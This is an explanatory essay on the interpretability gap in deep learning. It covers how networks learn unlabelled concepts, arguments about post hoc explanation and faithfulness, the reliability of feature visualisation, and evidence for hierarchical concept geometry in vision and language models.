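# The interpretability gap in deep learning: why learned concepts need separate explanation techniques, and how well those techniques work

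## What does a deep network learn that nobody specified?

Deep learning is a form of machine learning in which a neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through many layers of intermediate calculation. Engineers use an automatic procedure to adjust the network until its outputs are right on a large set of examples, rather than writing the calculations by hand. Such networks recognise speech, analyse medical scans and run chatbots, but their builders cannot look up what a given intermediate number means because nobody assigned it a meaning. The interpretability gap is the difference between what a network computes and what people can explain about how it does so. Most attempts to close the gap apply another technique to the network after training.

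### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which computes one number from the numbers it receives. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (its bias) and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and their activations form a vector. A layer of 1,000 neurons thus represents each input as a list of 1,000 numbers, which the next layer takes as input. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

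Training sets the weights. They start at small random values, so the first outputs are useless. An objective function measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones, and the training program works out, for every weight, how much the error would rise if that weight went up by a tiny amount. This list of sensitivities is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

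new weight = old weight − step size × sensitivity of the error to that weight

It repeats this with fresh batches of examples until the error stops falling, a procedure called gradient descent. Backpropagation computes the sensitivities by applying the chain rule from calculus, working backwards from the output. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in the *Nature* review *Deep learning*, compare the weights to knobs and write that a typical system of the time had hundreds of millions of them. The basic version of gradient descent uses only the error at the output, so a weight in an early layer changes to lower that error, regardless of what its neuron comes to respond to.

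### Concepts that come from data

Older systems learned from facts that people had picked out in advance. The *Introduction* to *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), a textbook, describes a program that recommended for or against caesarean delivery. A doctor gave the program facts about the patient, such as whether she had a uterine scar, and the program learned how each fact related to the outcome. It could not change how those facts were defined. Given the raw pixels of an MRI scan instead of the doctor's report, it would have made no useful predictions.

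In deep learning, training also determines the intermediate facts. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a computer that learns "a hierarchy of concepts", each built from simpler ones, so no person has to specify all the knowledge it needs. In their example of an image classifier, the first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) finds edges by comparing the brightness of neighbouring pixels, the second finds corners and contours as collections of edges, the third finds parts of objects, and the output layer names a car, a person or an animal. LeCun and colleagues gave nearly the same account in 2015, but cautiously, writing that the first layer "typically" represents edges and that the third "may" assemble parts. For them, the key aspect of deep learning is that these layers are "not designed by human engineers". In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) still believed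 that deep networks succeed because of the way each layer recombines the concepts of the one before. Whether trained networks actually contain such hierarchies is an empirical question.

People specify a good deal about a deep network. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the textbook's sixth chapter, covers the choice of how many layers to use, how many neurons to put in each, how to connect them, and which nonlinear function, objective and version of gradient descent to use. People also choose the data. If the data are labelled, people fix the meaning of the output too, because training raises the "cat" output on exactly the pictures that somebody labelled "cat". Some design choices also constrain the hidden layers. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images in 2015, groups of neurons share one set of weights, so they all detect the same pattern, each in a different part of the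 picture. This sharing partly determines the form of a learned concept, but it doesn't determine which pattern the neurons learn to detect.

Nobody specifies a network's weights, so nobody specifies what its hidden neurons respond to. The chapter explains that layers are called "hidden" because the training examples contain desired values only for the output layer. An activation also need not represent a property of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues compare part of what a layer holds to a counter or pointer in an ordinary program, which helps organise the processing but is unrelated to the content of the picture.

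### The transformer

Most networks that interpretability researchers now study are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, call the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Each token position then carries the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

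Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternately add to this sum. An attention layer moves information between tokens using several attention heads. Each head scores how well the current token matches each earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and adds information from those tokens in those proportions. An MLP layer consists of neurons like the ones above and works on each token position separately. The final vector is used to score every possible next token, and training raises the score of the token that came next. Training has no other objective, so grammar, topic and tone appear in the activations only to the extent that they help with that prediction.

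The residual stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, rotate the weights that connect to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the seventh number in the stream to mean anything by itself, and a search for concepts there has to consider combinations of numbers.

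### Concepts as directions

The usual way to do that is to treat a concept as a direction, a fixed vector d in the space of a layer's activations. Its value for a given input comes from the dot product with the activation vector a, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up:

d · a = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

If d has length 1, this number is the projection of a onto d. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that the reading works only if the projection changes monotonically with the presence of the property. A single neuron is the special case in which d has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is another reason to look at directions in general.

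The best-known example comes from word embeddings. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one "male to female" vector to "king" gives a vector near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pattern generalises unevenly. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached a reported 75% on such analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied benchmark. The survey separates the strong claim that networks represent all their concepts as directions from the weak claim that they represent some of them this way. The strong claim is false because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and no single direction can put Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. Many cases support the weak claim, including sentiment, grammatical number,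 and the latitude and longitude of places, but each holds for a particular model, layer and dataset.

One case in the survey also shows how a learned concept can differ from the one a person would have chosen. Researchers trained a small transformer only on records of moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes (small classifiers that detect a human concept from activations) to recover the board. Probes that distinguished black stones from white were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% in the network's middle layers when the probes distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" instead, which indicates that the network represented the board relative to the player rather than by colour.

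### Two networks that give the same answers

A network small enough to check by hand makes the freedom in training visible. The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is on. A linear model cannot compute it, and the best it can do, as *Deep Feedforward Networks* works out, is to answer 0.5 every time. One hidden layer of two neurons is enough. Network A is the chapter's own solution, and Network B is an alternative:

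- Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂
- Network B: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | A: h₁ | A: h₂ | A: y | B: h₁ | B: h₂ | B: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks are right on all four inputs, so both have zero error and the objective doesn't favor either one. The XOR column doesn't determine which concepts a network uses, and these two use different ones. In Network A, the first neuron counts how many inputs are on, the second is active only when both are on, and the output uses the second to cancel the count in that case. In Network B, the first neuron is active only when the first input is on and the second is off, the second neuron is active only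 in the reverse case, and the output adds them.

The two networks also keep different information about the input. Network A gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activation vector, so its hidden layer doesn't record which input was on. Network B does record this, but it gives "both off" and "both on" the same vector, (0, 0). "Both on" is a direction in Network A, because the dot product of the hidden activations with the vector (0, 1) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. No method that looks only at Network B's hidden layer can distinguish "both on" from "both off". A probe for "both on" would therefore work on Network A and fail on Network B, although the two networks behave identically on the whole task.

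The two networks behave identically on the task but not on inputs outside it. Given 0.5 and 0.5, Network A returns 1 because its output depends only on the sum of the inputs, while Network B returns 0 because its output is the size of their difference. The four training examples don't include this case, so each network's internal concepts determine its answer.

According to the same chapter, the solution training reaches depends on the random starting weights, and gradient descent would seldom find whole-number weights as clean as these. This variation may not be limited to such tiny problems. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) reports two somewhat larger networks that both learned the outline of an ellipse with about 99% accuracy, but whose hidden neurons draw their dividing lines in different places. However, the comparison pairs neurons by their position in the list,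 which is arbitrary, so some of the mismatch could come from similar neurons being listed in a different order.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a test that reshuffling cannot affect. They trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence had so far contained an odd number of ones, which is XOR extended to a string of any length. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of a set of neurons with those from a different input and checked whether the answer changed to match that input. The smallest set that carried the answer in more than 90% of these swaps had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In small GPT-2-type language models that differed only in their random seed, the corresponding number of attention heads was two or three, at a 95% threshold. These counts show that the networks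 spread the same information differently, but not whether the concepts differ in kind. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, though only for purely linear networks. It finds that solutions with the same input–output behaviour use different internal representations, and that they differ in what a linear probe can read from them and in how sensitive they are to noise.

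Even when a network's weights are fixed, what it has learned can remain ambiguous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and enumerated its subnetworks. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 different ways on average, all consistent with the activations. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, which suggests that more demanding tasks reduce the ambiguity, but the researchers found no further significant drop beyond four gates.

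## Why would understanding it take a separate technique?

The case for applying a separate technique to a trained network runs as follows:

1. Training, rather than a person, determines the concepts a network uses.
2. These concepts carry no labels. Weights and activations are numbers, with no record of what they stand for.
3. The network's outputs do not determine which concepts it uses.
4. People need an account of the network in human terms.
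5. Therefore, something has to translate what the network computes into those terms.

Training sets the hidden concepts because of how deep learning works, but whether what a network learns counts as a "concept" is an empirical question. The claim that numbers carry no labels is conceptual. The claim about outputs is partly conceptual and partly empirical. A single pair like the two XOR networks proves that identical answers can come from different concepts, but only experiments can show how much networks differ in practice. The premise about people depends on what they want the account for. The argument doesn't show that the translation must come from a technique applied after training, since a constraint built into the network could provide it instead, and it doesn't guarantee that any translation will succeed.

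### Full access without understanding

According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, and publishing it would remove that obstacle. A deep network is a black box for the first reason, so publishing its weights doesn't make it understandable.

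*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program: which algorithm it carries out (functional transparency), how its code carries out that algorithm (structural transparency), and what happened on one particular run, including the hardware and the data (run transparency). Anyone who has a network's weights and an input image can trace every neuron's response and predict the classification, but they still can't tell why the network classifies images correctly or how much each neuron contributed. They lack functional transparency because they know only the algorithm that trained the network, not the one it learned.

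Size is part of the problem. Creel gives the example of a computer-aided proof with thousands of cases, where a person could check any one case but might need more than a lifetime to check them all. Missing labels make even small networks hard to interpret. The XOR networks have only a handful of weights, yet a reader still has to work out that one neuron counts the inputs. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of philosophical work on interpretability, Beisbart and Räz (2022) say that scientists who know all of a network's parameters still don't understand it, because the neurons interact in such complex ways that their activity is hard to match to recognisable features of the data. Burrell (2016), quoted by Creel, traces the problem to a mismatch between high-dimensional optimisation and human-scale reasoning about meaning.

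### What transparency would require

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which extracts other useful information from a trained model. Transparency comes in three versions, and linear models have a clear advantage over deep networks in only one of them:

| Version | What a person must be able to do | Linear model | Deep network |
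|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time | Yes with few inputs, no with very many | No, unless it is very small |
| Decomposability | Make sense of each input, weight and calculation | Not if the inputs are heavily engineered | Inputs such as pixels make sense, hidden calculations usually do not |
| Algorithmic transparency | Prove how training will behave, for example that it reaches a unique solution | Yes | No |

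A linear model is a single weighted sum, which a person can follow with ten inputs but not with thousands. Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a linear model that large. Weights that look intuitive can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weakened immunity.

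Creel considers simulatability too weak a test if it requires following only one path through a program, since that path might lead straight to an error message. Understanding the whole program requires knowing how its parts relate.

Lipton's examples of post hoc explanation include written justifications, heat maps of important pixels and lists of similar training cases, all of which can be useful without revealing how the model works. Techniques for reading a network's internals fall between post hoc explanation and transparency, because researchers apply them after training but use them to try to see how the network works. Lipton accepts that the division is not absolute. In the broad sense, a post hoc explanation is any account of a trained network produced by a separate technique, whether it describes the network's inner workings or only how its outputs depend on its inputs.

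### How much the outputs leave open

In a purely linear network with one hidden layer, the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights (matrices). Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, and the output stays the same:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations, however, change from h to Qh. *Not all solutions are created equal* uses this kind of freedom to build a network that still places items correctly in a hierarchy, but whose hidden activations form an elephant when plotted. Such solutions are fragile. Networks that are robust to small random changes in their weights have much less freedom, and their activations have to reflect the structure of the task. Neither good performance on new inputs nor robustness to input noise imposes this constraint.

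Nonlinear networks that produce the same output can also differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to a website bred one by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, and the researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the first one's output. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry doesn't appear until the final layer, and changing single weights only distorts the picture. The researchers also examined combinations of neurons in the copy and found no hidden order.

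If large models resembled the trained copy, some human concepts would have no single counterpart in the network for a technique to find. That resemblance remains a hypothesis, since each network studied encodes only one picture.

Some mathematical results show that a model's outputs can nevertheless constrain its internal representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers models that turn a final vector into probabilities. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and one meets a condition on how varied its vectors are, then their final vectors differ only by an invertible linear transformation, which is the freedom that Q gives above. A concept that is a direction in one model is then also a direction in the other. But separately trained models almost never match exactly, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*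 (2025) proves that two models can have a very small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and still represent their inputs in dissimilar ways. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the positive result to earlier layers, but only if the rest of the network doesn't stretch or compress small differences too much, which is hard to test.

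This premise therefore holds in general, though under some conditions a network's outputs considerably narrow the possibilities for its hidden activations. The premise rules out learning a network's concepts from its behaviour alone. Even if the outputs determined every hidden activation, those activations would still not be labelled with the concepts they represent.

### Who needs human terms?

Someone who only wants accurate predictions may not need an explanation of the network. Lipton observes that if trusting a model just means being confident that it performs well, accuracy tests are enough. An explanation is needed when those tests miss something important. One of Lipton's examples is a model of pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the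 model to prioritize patients would have treated them less aggressively.

Beisbart and Räz discuss a more radical doubt from the philosopher Krishnan, who argues that people can define goals such as fairness without mentioning interpretability and should pursue them directly. They reply that interpretability, like money, may still be useful for many purposes at once.

The terms can also be new. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points to proposals that people should develop new language for what machines represent. The premise then requires only terms that people can learn, which allows for learned concepts that have no name yet.

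### Do symbolic models have the same problem?

Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the lack of labels is not unique to deep learning. A causal diagram might show that the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, that either can wet a pavement, and that a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand only because of the words, which play no part in the mathematics. If random strings replaced them, the model would make the same inferences. Finding out what a variable in the relabelled diagram stands for is the same problem as finding out what a neuron stands for.

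This is a good argument against treating a label as evidence, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally hard to interpret. One reader commented on the essay that a model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to decipher than one with 5,000, although neither would be readable if both had trillions. A label can also be backed by a measurement. When a doctor examines a patient and fills in the "uterine scar" entry of a medical program, the examination connects that variable to a fact about the patient, a connection that hidden neurons lack. Wentworth's argument therefore applies mainly to variables that nobody measures directly, and it implies that any large model that learns such variables from data also needs translation.

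### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin objects that the translation cannot be fully right. The explanations Rudin criticises are second models that reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. If such a model were completely faithful, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise it is wrong in some cases, for example one in ten if it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, and its users may not know which ones.

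Even when a second model closely matches the original's predictions, it may reach them from different features. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which built a linear model of the COMPAS tool's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, so COMPAS could have produced those scores without using race itself.

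The COMPAS case shows the danger of inferring a model's concepts from its outputs, but the argument in principle proves less. "Count the inputs that are on, and cancel the count if both are" describes one of the XOR networks exactly and is easier to read than its weights. Rudin would answer that such a network was interpretable all along, but a reader still needed the description to see that. An explanation can also cover only part of a network and be true of that part.

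Beisbart and Räz see a dilemma for large networks, since explanations of them seem to be either too complicated to use or false. They suggest one way out, which is to require that explanations be true but allow that people can gain some understanding from simplified models that are not true. Users of such a model need not believe anything false if they know where it goes wrong, so someone has to measure its errors.

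Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reach a similar position in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They accept that any explanation simpler than the model will deviate from it on some inputs, so a strict test will always produce a counterexample. They want researchers to instead measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, and to decide when it is faithful enough for practical use.

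### Built-in explanations and other alternatives

Rudin's remedy is to design models that provide their own explanations, which would make a separate technique unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs verifying like any other. According to Madsen and colleagues, such claims often fail because designers constrain only part of the model. In older language systems, for example, attention weights showed how much each intermediate vector counted. People took them to show how much each word counted, even though an earlier network had already mixed information between the words. Similarly, modular networks break a task into readable steps such as "find" and "filter", but each step is a neural network that may not do what its name suggests.

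Madsen and colleagues, who are equally critical of post hoc explanation, describe a cycle in which researchers propose promising techniques and others then show them to be unfaithful. They argue that without guarantees, nobody could recognise a faithful technique if one appeared. This history is a reason to distrust new methods until someone has tested them, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that none can work. The debunkings are also evidence that researchers can detect at least some failures.

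Their alternatives change how the network is trained without restricting its architecture. One is to make faithfulness easy to measure. Researchers often test whether a word mattered by deleting it, but a network may react oddly only because it was never trained on text with gaps. Training it on such text removes that complication. Another is to train the network so that a chosen explanation technique becomes faithful to it. Both still rely on a separate technique, but they train the network to suit it. The third is a network that explains itself in words. This would not need a separate technique to produce the explanation, but people would still need some way to check it.

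### What a technique has to achieve

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. To illustrate the difference, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. So human approval and improved human performance are not evidence of faithfulness.

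Tests of faithfulness also need assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify, but do not endorse, several that researchers commonly make. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The XOR networks are a counterexample, and a test based on this assumption would penalise a technique for correctly giving them different explanations. Another is that each part of the input contributes independently, which fails for XOR because the effect of switching on one input depends on the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

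An explanation must also be intelligible, which a printout of the weights is not, and complete enough for the question at hand. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. They show which part of the image the network uses but not how the network uses it. A developer tracing an error needs to know how the network uses it, while someone affected by a decision may need only the reasons for that decision.

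Finally, a technique has to do better than simpler alternatives. A probe might be compared with the same probe on an untrained network, and Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which the untrained network did equally well. Sometimes the simpler alternative is to replace the model. Rudin reports that three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does, so a court could use those rules instead and have no black box to explain.

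## Do the learned concepts form a hierarchy that people would recognise?

In the textbook account of an image classifier, edges combine into contours, contours into parts, and parts into objects. This account assumes both that later layers build their concepts from those of earlier layers and that people already have these concepts. Either assumption could be true without the other, since a network could build elaborate patterns that nobody has a name for, or detect dogs and wheels without assembling them from parts.

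"Hierarchy" can also mean either composition, as when cars have wheels and wheels have edges, or taxonomy, as when every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. Researchers have mostly looked for composition in vision networks and for taxonomies in language models, so an answer for one kind of network doesn't settle the question for the other.

### Edges, parts and objects

The pictures in the textbook's illustration come from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014), which traced activations back to pixels. Zeiler and Fergus ran many photographs through a trained network and kept those that most strongly activated a given neuron. They then set the other activations in that layer to zero and ran the remaining one backwards through approximate inverses of the earlier layers to show which shapes in the photograph produced it. In the second of five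 convolutional layers, the reconstructions showed corners and coloured edges. Neurons in the third layer responded to textures such as mesh and printed text, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. That order fits the textbook account, but people identified it by looking at selected neurons and naming what they saw. The reconstructions also don't show that the network computes a dog's face from the particular textures found one layer down.

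Feature visualisation does without the photograph. As Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, describe it, the method searches for the input that most strongly activates a neuron:

x* = the input x that maximises a(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation. The usual search is training in reverse. It holds the weights fixed, works out how the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, and adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises it. Left alone, this tends to produce something close to noise, so researchers add constraints that favour smooth, natural-looking images. The picture therefore depends partly on those constraints.

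In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced visual judgement with a measurement. They collected images in which people had marked the regions showing particular colours, textures, materials, parts and objects. For each neuron they marked the places where its activation was unusually high (the top 0.5% across the whole collection) and compared these with the labelled regions:

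overlap = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

The researchers counted a neuron as a detector of its best-matching concept if their overlap was above 0.04. In AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, while many more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. This supports the broad order of the textbook account and doesn't depend on anyone interpreting pictures. However, 0.04 is a lenient threshold, and the method can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled. A neuron that responds to an unlabelled pattern either falls below the threshold or is given the name of the closest labelled concept.

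### Can people rely on feature visualisations?

A visualisation can look meaningful without helping anyone predict what a neuron does, so Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested how much visualisations help in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a neuron and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic visualisations and 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

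Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* People saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different area covered, and had to say which copy activated the neuron more. They were right 67% of the time with visualisations and 60% of the time without help. Photographs and other simple aids worked as well as the visualisations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine vision models and found none whose neurons were easier to interpret than those of GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

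Visualisations can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave a network a small added circuit that distinguishes synthetic visualisations from natural photographs. The network behaved normally on photographs, but the visualisation of a neuron could show an arbitrary picture unrelated to that behaviour. The researchers found a milder version of the problem in ordinary networks, where visualisations and photographs of the same thing follow noticeably different paths through the layers. They also proved that feature visualisation cannot be reliable for networks in general without further assumptions. A visualisation is therefore best treated as a guess about what a neuron responds to, to be checked against natural images.

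### From grammar to meaning

For language, the classic evidence of ordered layers comes from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Language-analysis software traditionally worked in stages, identifying parts of speech, then sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which words refer to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) trained probes on the activations of each layer to see where the information for each stage became available. On average, it became available in the same order, from BERT's earlier layers to its later ones.

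Individual sentences didn't always follow this order. In a sentence saying that a baseball player "smoked Toronto", the probes on early layers classified "Toronto" as a place. In later layers, after the probes identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", they reclassified it as an organisation, the team. So an early step in the linguists' pipeline could depend on a later one. The probes tested only for linguists' categories, so they could not have revealed a stage that linguists had never defined.

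### Taxonomies as geometry

More recent work on language models asks how they represent the relation between "dog", "mammal" and "animal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive an answer from how a model chooses its next word. Write λ for the model's final vector and g(dog) for the vector that it uses to score the word "dog". The relative probability of two words is then

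P(dog) ÷ P(eagle) = exp(λ · (g(dog) − g(eagle)))

Suppose there is an "animal" vector, and that adding it to λ makes the next word more likely to name an animal. If it represents only "animal", it should not also favour dogs over eagles. Adding it must leave the ratio above unchanged, which happens only if

animal · (g(dog) − g(eagle)) = 0

The "animal" vector is then at right angles to the difference between any two animals. Park and colleagues extend this argument to prove that the vector is also at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". In such a model, each level of the taxonomy would add a new, independent component to the level above.

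They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each noun category from some of its words and checked it on the rest. If the theory is right, the held-out words should score about 1 on the vector and unrelated words about 0. The scores matched this prediction, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words. Results were similar for the verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. In a talk on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) also showed that similarities between the category vectors follow distances in WordNet, and that this match disappears with shuffled vectors.

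The right angles are weaker evidence. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and found the same geometry for meaningless categories. One of these, listed in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". "Joy" and "sadness" were also at right angles, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Even random, untrained word vectors gave the same result.

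An invented category can pass the right-angle test for two reasons. First, Park and colleagues rescale the word vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. This step, called whitening, pushes the vectors towards right angles with one another, and could make every pair exactly perpendicular if a model had at least as many dimensions as words. If three such words a, b and c are called "bleggs", the vector a + b + c has the same dot product with each of them, so it is at right angles to the difference between any two, and the invented category passes. Second, although real models have more words than dimensions, random vectors in n dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine of the angle between them averages 0 and typically deviates by about 1/√n, or 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Neither reason explains the result on held-out words, however. There is no reason to expect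 a vector for a random list of words to fit further words from the same list, and Park and colleagues' shuffled vectors did not.

### Where the taxonomy comes from

If the taxonomy is real, it may reflect the text more than any special mechanism in the model. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism". After correcting for how common each word is, they find that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet.

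They then prove what this implies for word2vec, an older and much simpler method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence. They assume a perfectly symmetrical tree of words in which co-occurrence depends only on distance. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves the pattern of co-occurrence unchanged, so each main direction of variation among the vectors must either ignore a split or give its two sides opposite signs. Splits between larger branches account for more of the variation. In their example, the first direction is roughly the same for all words, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec and also in Gemma 2B's word vectors, so a model can learn a recognisable taxonomy without any component designed for taxonomies.

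*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) finds that simplified networks learn categories faster when those categories account for more of the structure in the data, so they learn the broad categories in a taxonomy before the narrow ones. It also notes that some properties, such as being male or female, are shared by animals on distant branches of the taxonomy. A network that learns such data therefore need not organise everything as a single hierarchy.

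### Taxonomies in the middle layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for taxonomies in a model's intermediate layers rather than the word vectors at the output. They studied four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, and kept only relations that the model identified correctly in a quiz. For each level, they fitted a linear map from the activations for the smaller item to those for the larger one, and used it to compute a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan".

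They evaluated these directions in two ways. Accuracy is how often the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product with an item's activations. For causality, they edited the activations for, say, "Paris" by subtracting "part of France" and adding "part of Germany", and counted a success if the model then rated Germany as more likely than France. The tests used branches of the taxonomy absent from the fitting, such as Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a simple baseline that averages the activations of each parent's members, were:

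| Domain | Accuracy, averaging | Accuracy, fitted map | Successful edits, fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41% | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 29% | 52% | 35% |
| People | 47% | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 44% | 72% | 57% |

Much of the human taxonomy is therefore present in the middle layers, though with gaps. For example, the method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but placed cetaceans among the fish. The method also could not always use the information it read to change a model's answer. On examples that all four models knew, reading accuracy for organisms was 80% in Qwen3 14B, but only 12% of edits succeeded. In Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the figures were 90% and 65%. The taxonomies for places, people and organisms occupied different parts of the activation space, with 150 to 250 dimensions each, but their internal arrangements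 were similar.

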